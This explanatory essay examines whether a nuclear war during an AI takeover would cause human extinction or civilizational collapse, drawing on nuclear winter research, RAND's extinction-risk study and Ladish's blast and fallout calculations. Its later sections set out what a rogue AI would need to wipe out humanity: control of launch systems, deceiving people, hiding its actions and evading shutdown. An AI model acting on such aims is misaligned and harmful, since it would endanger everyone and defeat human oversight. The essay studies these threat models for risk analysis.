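# Nuclear War in AI Takeover Scenarios: Extinction or Civilizational Collapse

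## What a nuclear war would do, and what counts as extinction or collapse

Some scenarios of AI takeover, in which artificial intelligence systems seize power from humanity, include a nuclear war between states. Writers who take these scenarios seriously disagree about whether the war would kill everyone, or kill a great many people and leave the rest to rebuild or live under whatever AI systems survived. Scientists have argued since the early 1980s about how bad a nuclear war would be, mostly about how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, how much it would dim the sun, and how many people would starve as a result.

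### Today's arsenals

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2025), a count that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, estimates that these countries owned roughly 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. About 2,400 of those are retired and await dismantlement, and the other 9,745 or so are in military stockpiles. Only some 4,012 are deployed, of which 3,912 are long-range warheads on missiles or at bomber bases and about 100 are shorter-range American bombs in Europe. The rest of the stockpile is in storage. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives the same totals and adds that 2,100 to 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert.

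The United States and Russia own about 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, so the size of a war depends above all on whether those two fight it. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them. The world total was far larger in the Cold War, peaking at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. It is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads; the usable stockpile has begun to grow again. New START, which limited each of the two countries to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. All these stockpile figures are outside estimates, since most nuclear states publish almost nothing about their arsenals.

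A nuclear war would probably not use every available warhead. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, suggests that a country at war would fire around half of its arsenal. Its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, and its scenario for a war between regional powers has 150. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield weapons, so their predictions are for a much larger war.

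### Blast, fallout and climate

A nuclear explosion kills first through blast and heat. The shock wave knocks down buildings, and the flash burns people and lights fires kilometres away. The bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people in the immediate aftermath, and radiation killed more later.

A nuclear explosion on or near the ground produces radioactive fallout by pulverising whatever is beneath it and carrying the debris up into the mushroom cloud. The heavier particles are highly radioactive and land nearby within a day, while the finer ones drift around the world and settle over a much longer time. The National Academies did not assess fallout because Congress had left it out of the committee's task.

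The remaining way a nuclear war could kill is through nuclear winter, which is years of cooling and dimmed sunlight after soot from the fires has risen high into the atmosphere. Blast and local fallout do the most harm in the countries where the bombs land, but a nuclear winter would reach nearly every country, including those that had no part in the war. According to Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, the US government scientists responsible for understanding the effects of nuclear weapons were completely unaware of the idea until a group of scientists published it in 1983.

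### From detonation to famine

Nuclear winter is the end of a sequence, and each step has its own conditions.

Nuclear detonations can start fires by igniting nearby fuel. A city holds far more fuel than the open country around a missile silo, so the same number of warheads can start much larger fires in cities than at silos.

Next, the fires have to take hold and spread. The flash ignites whatever will burn. The blast wave arrives a moment later and may blow the flames out or leave smouldering rubble that grows into larger fires. Nobody understands this interaction well. How the fires then develop depends heavily on the fuel load, the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area. With enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose heat draws in strong winds from all sides and drives up a tall column of smoke. With less fuel, the wind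 is more likely to push the fire across the ground as a line of flame.

The fire must also produce smoke with enough black carbon, or soot, the dark part that absorbs sunlight and causes most of the cooling at the surface. Researchers measure soot in teragrams (Tg), and one teragram is one million tonnes. Smoke also contains other carbon compounds, and the proportions in smoke from a burning modern city are very uncertain.

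The soot also has to reach the stratosphere, where it can stay for years. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere is above the rain, and its air mixes very little up and down because it grows warmer with height. A strong fire may drive smoke directly into the stratosphere. Smoke that stops a little short may still get there by self-lofting, in which sunlight warms the dark particles and they heat the surrounding air, which rises and carries them up.

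Once in the stratosphere, the soot spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly and the oceans slowly. Rainfall patterns begin to change within about two weeks. Damage to the ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light through. Scouras and colleagues report that published estimates of cooling range from one to two degrees Celsius for a regional war with a hundred small weapons to potentially tens of degrees for the most extreme cases.

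Cold, drought and reduced sunlight then cut harvests. A failed harvest causes famine if stored food, trade and substitute foods do not make up the shortfall. At this point, the outcome depends as much on how governments and frightened people behave as on the weather.

A break at any link stops the effect. The arithmetic of the smoke makes this plain, because the soot that matters for the climate is a product:

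area burned × fuel load × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere

If any one of these is close to zero, so is the result, however large the others are. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found such a case in 2018, in a study that the National Academies summarise. They simulated the fires from a regional nuclear war, using the fuel in a generic American suburb. Most of the soot stayed below 12 kilometres, roughly the top of the layer where weather occurs, and the simulated climate showed no statistically significant change. When the same team instead assumed that 5 Tg of soot was already in the stratosphere, the simulated surface cooled by as much as two degrees. On this evidence, the disagreement is much more about the fires and their smoke than about what soot does once it reaches the stratosphere.

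A doubtful step may still be correct, though. Scouras and colleagues think even a moderate nuclear winter could kill as many people as the weapons' direct effects, or more. Uncertainty also accumulates across the steps, so someone who is fairly sure about each one can still be very unsure about the resulting famine.

### What the words mean

Extinction is the death of every human. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any remaining humans unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Extinction can be slow, and *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. The organisers of some forecasting tournaments more loosely count fewer than 5,000 survivors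 as extinction. They may also ask about lesser disasters. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with a researcher behind one such tournament, "catastrophic risk" means the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years.

Civilizational collapse is the loss of states, industry and large-scale cooperation across most of the world, while some people survive. It has no fixed death toll and may last a few decades or forever.

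An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risk* (2013) put premature extinction alongside the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. "Premature" matters because every species dies out eventually. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several ways to make the idea exact and leans towards one that compares expected values. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

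E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

Here E(now) is the expected value of humanity's whole future as things stand, E(C) is what it would be if C happened, and E(X) is what it would be if humanity died out at once and painlessly. C has to destroy a large fraction, α, of the expected value that extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90 percent for α but would also accept 50.

Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 points as things stand and 0 after extinction, and that α is 90 percent. If a war leaves survivors with a 95 percent chance of complete recovery, and the future is worth 0 without recovery, the war reduces the future's expected value by 5 points. The war is horrific but not an existential catastrophe. If the chance of recovery is instead 5 percent, the expected loss is 95 points, and the war is an existential catastrophe even if it kills the same number of people.

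In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, whether or not anyone dies. Redwood Research also requires that no other group of humans controls the systems, so a general using AI to stage a coup would not qualify. Its definition also excludes systems that gain their power through trades with humans, if the systems largely honour those trades.

### Three cases

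Suppose first that a war and the famine after it kill 90 percent of humanity. Roughly 800 million people are left, and their descendants rebuild over some centuries. This would be by far the worst disaster in human history and almost certainly a civilizational collapse, but it would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) calls disasters from which humanity could eventually recover "endurable", but adds that this does not make them acceptable.

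If only a few thousand people survived, this might count as extinction under the 5,000-survivor rule. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, would disagree, because in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) he counts only a complete wipeout as extinction. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Two forecasters could therefore imagine the same war and report different probabilities of extinction. Whether the war was an existential catastrophe would depend on what happened to the survivors' descendants, which might stay unclear for a very long time.

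In the last case, billions of people are alive, the power stations run, and an AI that nobody can remove is in charge. This is a takeover without extinction, and possibly without collapse. If it is permanent and prevents most of what people could have achieved, it is also an existential catastrophe. Greaves discusses a similar case, in which powerful AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but its subjects don't know this and still hope to overthrow it. On the account Greaves prefers, the catastrophe happens when the regime becomes impossible to remove, rather than when its subjects find out.

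### Four views

Writers on nuclear war and human survival take four positions that matter here.

- Nuclear war could end humanity by itself, through a winter so severe that nobody outlasts it, a possibility that Sagan (1983) complained some policymakers were dismissing as alarmist.
- Nuclear war alone would leave survivors, because, as Vermeer argues, people are too numerous and too widely scattered for explosions, fallout and winter to kill them all.
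- Nuclear war would be one stage of an AI takeover, since, as the Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), an AI only has to break human resistance to win control, and could cause extinction later by other means.
- Collapse without extinction could be just as final, if the survivors' descendants never got back to an advanced civilization.

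The only direct contradiction is between the claim that nuclear war could kill everyone and the claim that it would leave survivors. Someone who is sure that people would survive the war can still believe that an AI would kill them afterwards, or that civilization would never recover.

People who hold these views disagree on a few factual questions: how much soot burning cities would put into the stratosphere, how many people would survive the cold and hunger, whether the survivors could rebuild, and whether an AI that wanted humanity gone would have to kill them itself.

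## The view that nuclear war could end humanity by itself

The scientists who first described nuclear winter, in 1983, said only that nobody could rule out a large nuclear war killing everyone. Many people have since taken them to mean that it probably would.

### The 1983 warnings

In December 1983 the journal *Science* published two papers on the subject in one issue. The first, *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), used models from research on volcanic eruptions to simulate the dust and smoke from several dozen possible wars. It is usually called TTAPS, after its authors, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan.

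The baseline war in TTAPS had 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). A fifth of that yield fell on urban or industrial targets. The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly 50,000 weapons between them at the time, so they could have fought a much larger war. Today, a war with that many explosions would take more warheads than all nine nuclear states have in their military stockpiles.

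The astronomer Carl Sagan explained the smoke assumptions to general readers in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983). In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burn, consuming 100 kilograms of material per square metre, and 1.1 percent of that material rises as smoke. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburb burn, at 15 kilograms per square metre, with 3.6 percent rising as smoke. This comes to about 137 million tonnes of smoke, nine tenths of it from the suburbs, excluding forest fires. Soot is only part of this smoke. Sagan put the threshold for severe climatic effects at very roughly 100 million tonnes of smoke, injected almost all at once.

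With that much smoke and dust, the simulated skies of the northern mid-latitudes darkened within one to two weeks. Average light fell to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures dropped below freezing. A far smaller war, with 1,000 explosions totalling 100 megatons, all on the centres of 100 cities, gave a similar result. In the most extreme of the five wars that Sagan described, which used three quarters of the world's arsenals, daylight across the Northern Hemisphere averaged about 0.1 percent of normal, too little for any photosynthesis.

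The model was crude. It moved particles up and down but not sideways, so it left out the winds that would have mixed ocean warmth into the continents. Sagan thought that including these winds might make the northern cooling about 30 percent milder, for example a drop of 30 degrees Celsius instead of 40. He also listed omitted factors that could make the cooling worse, such as dry upper air that would keep smoke aloft longer. According to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, Soviet scientists announced they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions.

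On human survival, Turco and colleagues warned only that cold, darkness and radioactivity could pose "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species". That wording assumes some people would survive, at least at first. Whoever summarized the paper for NASA's catalogue went further, writing that many species, "including humans, may not survive the war".

The other paper, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* (Ehrlich et al., 1983), concluded that the human population could conceivably fall "to prehistoric levels or below", and that extinction "cannot be excluded". According to the US Department of Energy's record of the paper, this was the consensus of the meeting it was based on, where about 40 biologists reviewed the TTAPS results.

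Sagan quoted a longer statement from the same group of biologists. They thought that almost any realistic nuclear exchange between the superpowers was likely to cause a mass extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that in that event the extinction of Homo sapiens could not be excluded. They considered the loss of other species likely but human extinction only possible. Their closest statement to a forecast for humans was that there might eventually be no survivors in the Northern Hemisphere.

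Sagan wrote that the death of every person on Earth "now seems possible", but also that "we do not and cannot know that the worst would happen". He thought the possibility should still weigh heavily because extinction would prevent all future generations from being born. If the population stayed level, people lived about 100 years each, and humanity lasted as long as a typical successful species, roughly ten million years, then some 500 trillion people were still to come. By this count, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Someone who accepts this calculation would give great weight to even a small chance of extinction.

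### How the harms could compound

None of the harms on the 1983 list would obviously reach everyone. The case for extinction depends on the harms happening together, and on what Sagan called synergisms, where two harms combined do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

For example, a healthy adult with excellent medical care has about an even chance of surviving a sudden radiation dose of 450 rads. Sagan expected that a dose of 350 rads or lower would kill half of people who were cold, hungry and without doctors. Radiation and ultraviolet light would also weaken immune systems. Birds tolerate radiation less well than the insects they eat do, so the insects that spread disease would multiply just as medicine disappeared.

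People whose crops had failed would turn to wild plants, game and fish, but the cold and dark would be destroying those too. Two thirds of species live within 25 degrees of the equator and have little tolerance for sudden cold. The tiny floating plants at the base of the ocean food chain need light. In many places the ground would freeze to a depth of about a metre, making fresh water hard to get. Sagan pointed out that nobody had tested this combination of stresses even on an ecosystem as small as an aquarium.

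Climate models have improved greatly since then, but they still include only part of this. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, has worked for two decades with Brian Toon, who co-wrote the TTAPS paper and is now at the University of Colorado. Their teams, often called the Rutgers-Colorado group, produce the best-known modern simulations of severe nuclear winters. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) simulated a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They expected ozone loss as well as cooling, but left the effects of the ozone loss to later work.

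Social breakdown is even harder to model. The group's famine calculations assume by default that countries stop trading food, Robock explained in *Alan Robock on Nuclear Winter, Famine, and Geoengineering* (2022), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and nuclear risks. He left it to other experts to determine whether some groups within a country would get far more food than others. He said that physicists have equations for the atmosphere, but human behaviour is much more complicated.

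Toon described what such a breakdown might look like in another interview that month, the Future of Life Institute's *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* (2022). The world stores about 60 days of grain, and a big city has less than a week's food. With the refineries bombed, there would be no fuel to move food or run tractors. People would begin to starve within a month or two, and soon too few would be left to plant the next crop.

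The strongest argument for this view is that every published death toll omits some effects, many of which would make matters worse. Sagan observed that the effects overlooked in studies of nuclear war had almost always turned out to be bad. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* makes a similar argument about extinction in general, saying that humans are so hardy that a combination of catastrophes is the most likely way they would die out.

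This is a serious argument, but it proves less than it seems to, partly because some of the harms look smaller after closer study. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume II*, an international scientific review from the mid-1980s, concluded that local fallout would cause virtually all the radiation deaths and that global fallout would not reach levels that kill widely. Its scenario assumed little or no targeting in the Southern Hemisphere. The argument therefore can't rely much on radiation, or on its further effects, to kill people far from any explosion. Robock also recalls that the refinements of the 1980s did not go as Sagan expected, since some made the predicted winter milder and others made it worse.

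The number of people who could survive a famine also makes extinction through compounding harms harder. If famine left two billion people alive, the population would have to shrink another 400,000-fold to fall below 5,000, the loosest definition of extinction. Five further disasters, each killing nine people in ten, would still leave 20,000. Compounding could cause extinction only if the later harms reached remote islands and fishing villages about as thoroughly as they reached everyone else, or if each disaster left the survivors much less able to withstand the next. Sagan's synergisms are a reason to worry about the second possibility, but nobody has shown that they would weaken survivors enough to cause extinction.

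### The asteroid comparison

The other main argument is an analogy with a past mass extinction. In *Earth in Flames*, Toon and Robock (2025) compare nuclear winter with the aftermath of the asteroid that hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula 66 million years ago. About 75 percent of known species died out, including all the dinosaurs except the ancestors of birds.

The comparison led to the theory of nuclear winter. In the early 1980s, soon after researchers at Berkeley linked the dinosaurs' extinction to an asteroid, Toon gave a talk on how the debris could have killed them. Someone in the audience asked about nuclear weapons, since they also put a lot of material into the air. Toon telephoned Richard Turco, and the two went back to a question they had once looked at and dropped.

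In Toon's account, the asteroid impact threw rock into space, and the rock fell back all over the planet as a dense swarm of shooting stars. Their glow set forests and grasslands on fire. Smoke blocked the sun, temperatures fell, and photosynthesis in the oceans stopped. The floating plants died, then the small animals that ate them, then the fish. Most of the particles fell out of the air within a year or two, though some may have taken a decade, and Toon thinks the die-off probably lasted about ten years. A layer of soot and rock about a centimetre thick still marks the event around the world.

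Toon and Robock argue that a few hundred nuclear weapons used on densely populated cities could create the same types of conditions. Nobody can test this by experiment, so a natural case is useful evidence. It shows that smoke can darken and cool the entire planet, and that food chains on land and at sea can fail together when this happens. A sceptic might otherwise dismiss these parts of the theory as products of a computer model.

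By Toon's own estimate, even the largest nuclear war would make only about 1 percent as much soot as the asteroid impact, which he says left the surface as dark as on a moonless night. A war between Russia and the United States would make about a thousand times as much smoke as a big Canadian forest fire. The fire barely affected anyone's weather and the asteroid caused a mass extinction, but the gap between them is so wide that they give little indication of how much soot it would take to kill all humans.

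Toon estimates that perhaps 10 percent of mammal species survived even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, many of them small animals that lived in burrows. Humans are at a disadvantage because they are large and eat a lot, but unlike dinosaurs, they can fish, store food, make clothes and keep a fire going.

### What Robock and Toon expect

Robock and Toon expect people to survive. Asked about a war between the United States and Russia in the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon* (2016), Robock called Sagan's talk of human extinction "an exaggeration" and said it was hard to think of a scenario that would produce it. He gave the example of New Zealand, where the surrounding ocean would soften the cold, presumably no bombs would fall, and people could eat fish and dead sheep. He said survivors would return to "caveman days", without modern medicine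 or anything he would call civilization, but "we probably couldn't make ourselves extinct that way".

In the same conversation, Toon recalled 1980s research on what would happen if nobody could grow or import food for about a year. It concluded that the population would fall to a few hundred million, about as many as primitive agriculture could support. He too thought New Zealanders would survive, though without working generators or fuel for their boats and tractors.

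Their more recent statements fit this. When he announced the book, Robock (2025) wrote that six billion people might starve after a war involving Russia, NATO and the United States, which would leave roughly two billion of today's eight billion people alive. He told the NZ Herald that year that a nuclear winter "could kill most of humanity", and that New Zealand would have just enough food for everyone if people shared it evenly and cooperated.

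The message gets garbled for understandable reasons. The book's subtitle is about how humans can avoid "a similar fate" to the dinosaurs'. In 2016 Robock said that an American first strike on Russia would kill everybody in the United States through climate change alone, even if Russia never fired back, and a listener could easily assume the same of the whole world. When Gus Docker, who hosted the 2022 interviews, asked him whether using all of America's weapons would destroy life on Earth, Robock answered "Yeah" and went straight on to talk about the attacking country starving. His reply to this leading question was careless and is hard to reconcile with what he says when discussing extinction itself.

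Docker also suggested to Toon that a disaster like nuclear winter might be the most likely way for humanity to go extinct. Toon replied that he would bet against humans lasting much longer as a species, but for reasons that had "nothing to do with nuclear war". He expects people who settle on Mars to evolve into something else. He added that civilizations destroying themselves with nuclear weapons was a serious concern. But a writer on AI who cites the Rutgers-Colorado models as showing that nuclear war would wipe out humanity credits Robock and Toon with a conclusion they do not draw.

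### Who holds which claim today

The claim that a large nuclear war would probably cause extinction has very little expert support. Docker's suggestion comes close, but it only ranks nuclear winter as the likeliest of several ways humanity could die out, all of which may be unlikely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* predicts a decade of Ice Age cold and the starvation of most people and animals, but even this essay calls extinction debatable. It leaves open whether the few remaining people could live in a radioactive and toxic environment.

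The view that extinction cannot be ruled out is much more common, and more reasonable. Sagan and the Ehrlich group held it, and it is also the position of that essay. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues for caution in general because anything capable of killing every human would be either historically very improbable or unprecedented, which leaves deep uncertainty about all such events. Robock's "probably" also leaves a slight possibility of extinction. He and Sagan differ over how seriously to take that possibility, and neither claimed to have proved that someone would always survive or that no one would.

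## The view that nuclear war alone would leave survivors

Robock and Toon expect survivors because of what they know about climate and food. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at RAND, came to expect the same by trying to work out how an AI could kill everyone. They published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025.

### RAND's hypothesis

The three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, they thought humans were too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. A single convincing scenario would disprove this. They chose this method partly because they distrusted the usual one, in which forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, often at between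 0 and 10 percent.

They counted only complete extinction, and they asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario that only might kill everyone doesn't refute it. Even so, the hypothesis did not fully hold. The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. They judged that mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases "does present a true extinction threat", though they were unsure what part AI would play in it. Nuclear weapons were the only case where they found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". The team started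 out sceptical but still reported threats in the other two cases, so its nuclear finding deserves more trust than it would if all three findings had been reassuring.

That finding, however, combines the claim that an AI would struggle to get nuclear weapons used with the claim that using them would not kill everyone. Vermeer separates the two in his article by supposing that an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Even then, he writes, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would "most likely" fall short of extinction. This second claim is the relevant one for a war between states, because it does not depend on who starts the war. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* quotes the report's similarly cautious statement that a single nuclear winter is "unlikely to be an extinction risk". "Unlikely" is much weaker than "no plausible way", and it fits the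 evidence better.

Vermeer gives three reasons to expect survivors. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, with only about one warhead for every 650,000 people. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even if the weapons burned the places with the most fuel, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs (discussed in a later section).

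The asteroid comparison is the least helpful of the three reasons because it gives little idea of how much soot people could survive. None of the three deals directly with hunger, which would probably kill far more people than the explosions.

Not everyone accepts that nuclear war alone would leave survivors. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports on a Lancet study that lists nuclear war among this century's extinction threats but calls it unlikely. The likelihood of a war, however, reveals little about its effects, and RAND was asking what would happen if the weapons were used.

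### Blast

The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish had already argued for the same conclusion in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* (2020), using calculations that anyone can check to assess blast, fallout and climate in turn. He gets the size of the Earth wrong, and correcting the mistake changes his argument more than his conclusion.

A one-megaton explosion makes a fireball that covers about 3 square kilometres and kills nearly everyone within it. Over a much larger circle, with a radius of 7 kilometres and an area of 155 square kilometres, the pressure wave is strong enough to knock down most houses. Many people in that circle would live, but Ladish assumes, to be on the safe side, that they all die. He also assumes 14,000 warheads, roughly the world total when he wrote, of one megaton each:

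14,000 × 155 km² = 2.17 million km²

This is about 250 times the area of metropolitan New York. He compares it with 510 million square kilometres, which he calls the Earth's land surface. He puts the area of the world's cities at 2 percent of that, or 10.2 million square kilometres. On these figures, the blast would cover only about a fifth of all urban land.

But 510 million square kilometres is the surface area of the whole planet, including oceans. Land covers about 149 million, and the 2 percent of it that is urban comes to roughly 3 million. So on his assumptions about the weapons, the blast would cover nearly three quarters of the world's urban land, which removes most of the safety margin.

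The yield is wrong in the other direction, as Ladish knew. He writes that the average warhead is probably closer to 100 kilotons, a tenth of a megaton. The energy of an explosion spreads out through a volume, so the radius of a given level of damage grows roughly as the cube root of the yield. Area grows as the square of the radius:

area ∝ yield^(2/3)

A warhead with a tenth of the yield therefore damages about 0.1^(2/3), or 22 percent, of the area, which is 33 square kilometres instead of 155. The table shows the resulting total, taking urban land as 2 percent of real land.

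| Warheads | Yield of each | Area per warhead (km²) | Total area (km²) | Share of urban land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 (Ladish's sum) | 1 megaton | 155 | 2,170,000 | 73% |
| 14,000 | 100 kilotons | 33 | 470,000 | 16% |
| 12,187 (all that exist today) | 300 kilotons | 69 | 850,000 | 28% |
| 12,187 | 100 kilotons | 33 | 410,000 | 14% |
| 2,000 (the National Academies' largest baseline war) | 100 kilotons | 33 | 67,000 | 2% |

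These totals are still too high for a real war because they assume that every warhead works, no two circles overlap and nobody inside a circle survives. The least certain figure is that cities cover 2 percent of the world's land, since estimates depend on what counts as urban. If the true figure were 1 percent, every share in the last column would double, but today's arsenal at 100 kilotons per warhead would still cover only 27 percent of urban land. Outside the cities, blast would barely matter because 410,000 square kilometres is less than 0.3 percent of the world's land.

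Ladish's other argument about blast, which he considers more obvious, is that nuclear states threaten one country or a few, never the cities of the entire world. If NATO, Russia and China all went to war at once, explosions would still spare Africa, South America and other neutral regions. This is a good argument about wars that governments choose to fight, but it is weaker in a takeover scenario, where whatever caused the war may not share the governments' aims. The limit on the total area that explosions can destroy applies in both cases.

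### Fallout

The same mistake does more damage to the sum for fallout. By Ladish's estimate, a one-megaton explosion at ground level would contaminate about 8,000 square kilometres with radiation above 100 rads per hour. For 14,000 warheads:

14,000 × 8,000 km² = 112 million km²

He notes that this is less than his 510 million, but concedes that it is presumably enough to cover everywhere people live. It is three quarters of Earth's actual land area, including Antarctica.

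Realistic yields reduce this figure too, and by more than they reduce the blast area, because the amount of radioactive material, and so the contaminated area, grows roughly in direct proportion to yield. Today's 12,187 warheads at 100 kilotons each would contaminate nearly 10 million square kilometres, or 6.5 percent of the world's land. That is less than the area of cropland alone, about 16 million square kilometres, which supports RAND's point about farmland, but it is more than three times the area of all the cities. Fallout could in principle cover every city on Earth, so the case for survivors there depends on where it lands, how fast it decays and whether people take shelter.

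Fallout lands unevenly because the wind carries it in long plumes, so one district may get many times a lethal dose while another gets almost none. Ladish thinks a few populated areas would almost certainly escape even if someone tried to cover them all. Explosions high above the ground do the most blast damage to a city but leave little fallout nearby, so no war could reach the worst-case totals for blast and fallout together. The finest particles travel between continents, but they usually land after losing most of their radioactivity. This agrees with SCOPE's finding in the 1980s that global fallout would not cause widespread deaths.

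Ladish's calculation understates the effect of radioactive decay. He reasons that because a dose of 400 rads kills about half the people who receive it, 100 rads per hour would kill almost everyone in the open. That would be true if the rate stayed at 100, but by a standard civil-defence rule of thumb, it falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A rate of 100 rads per hour after one hour falls to about 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks.

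Added up hour by hour, the dose to a person standing in the open at the edge of the contaminated area would reach about 235 rads after one day and 340 after two weeks. The two-week dose is close to the 350 rads that Sagan expected to kill half of people who were cold, hungry and without doctors. It would not kill everyone, and people who went indoors would receive less.

In a cellar or covered trench that let in a tenth of the radiation, the two-week dose would be about 34 rads, too little to make most people ill. Someone who came out then would face about 2 rads a day, and the rate would keep falling. Ladish thinks people could build many such shelters in a day or two with shovels and boards. They would also need food and water inside. Closer to the explosion, about a seventh of the contaminated area starts out above 1,000 rads per hour, ten times the rate at the edge, and people there would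 need thicker walls and a longer stay, or some way to leave.

Damaged nuclear power stations are a separate worry because they hold far more radioactive material than a warhead, and it stays dangerous for longer. Ladish expects that even a nuclear explosion would not spread this material more than several hundred kilometres. The contamination could make large regions unlivable without changing the risk of extinction much.

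The National Academies' review did not cover fallout, so it cannot be used to test this argument. But the argument holds even if most people in the countries under attack die, as long as some people are upwind, underground or on another continent. For fallout alone, it seems very hard to deny that some would be.

### Cold and hunger

Of the three mechanisms, Ladish considers only climate even remotely plausible as a cause of extinction. He starts with the most severe scenario that Robock's group published in 2007, in which fires put 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. A year later, northern summers are 10 to 30 degrees Celsius colder than normal. Most people would probably starve. Near the equator, though, the cooling is about 5 degrees, and he thinks some farming could continue there. After 10 to 15 years, most of the world could farm again, with smaller harvests.

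Food stores would help some groups reach that point. Ladish expects small groups to seize and guard stocks that would last them for years, though not necessarily for the entire nuclear winter, and to use the time to find other food. He admits that his confidence in human adaptability is a guess and that he had not seen a thorough study of it.

So the argument is least rigorous where the danger is greatest. Starving refugees might overwhelm the few places that could still grow food. If farming stopped, people used to shops and tractors might be very bad at hunting and gathering. Either would greatly increase the death toll. Extinction would require such failures nearly everywhere before sunlight returned, even among fishing communities and remote islanders. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the same arithmetic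 applies to a famine.

Ladish also thinks the Robock group's models probably overestimate the cooling, mainly because he finds Reisner's work on city fires more convincing. If he is right, the severe scenario is unlikely, but his argument that some people would survive doesn't depend on this. A later section covers the dispute over cooling.

His remaining argument is that military planners know about nuclear winter and can reduce the risk by not aiming at cities. He had talked with some of the American officials responsible and found them well aware of nuclear winter. This is the weakest part of the essay. As he says, awareness doesn't guarantee good judgement, the plans are secret, and as far as outsiders know, American plans include cities in some circumstances. The argument also assumes that the planners are still in charge, which an AI takeover would put in doubt.

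Ladish puts the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would cause extinction below 1 percent. His estimate applies only to the arsenals that existed when he wrote, and he warns that many more warheads, or very different ones, could make extinction more likely. The world has fewer warheads now. Covering all urban land with blast would take about 89,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each, more than existed even at the peak in 1986.

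### What an AI would still need

If people live through the war, an AI that wanted humanity extinct would have more to do. Vermeer and his colleagues list four things it would need, and in Scientific American he says that its project would fail without all of them:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as those that launch nuclear weapons
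- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to survive and keep operating without humans to maintain it

The last of these matters most after a nuclear war. According to RAND, some people would survive the initial disaster in all of its scenarios, so the AI would have to take further action against them while society was falling apart. To do that, it would need electricity, spare parts and working machines. In the pathogen scenario, as The Sociable quotes it, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. A nuclear war would make this problem worse by destroying power stations and factories as well as killing the people who run them. An AI that still relied on human workers could therefore disable itself by starting a nuclear war.

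Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a rogue AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. Evading oversight is on RAND's list. Copying itself would help an AI survive an attempt to delete it, but the copies would still run on computers that somebody has to power and repair. An AI could therefore be very hard to switch off and still depend on people to keep running.

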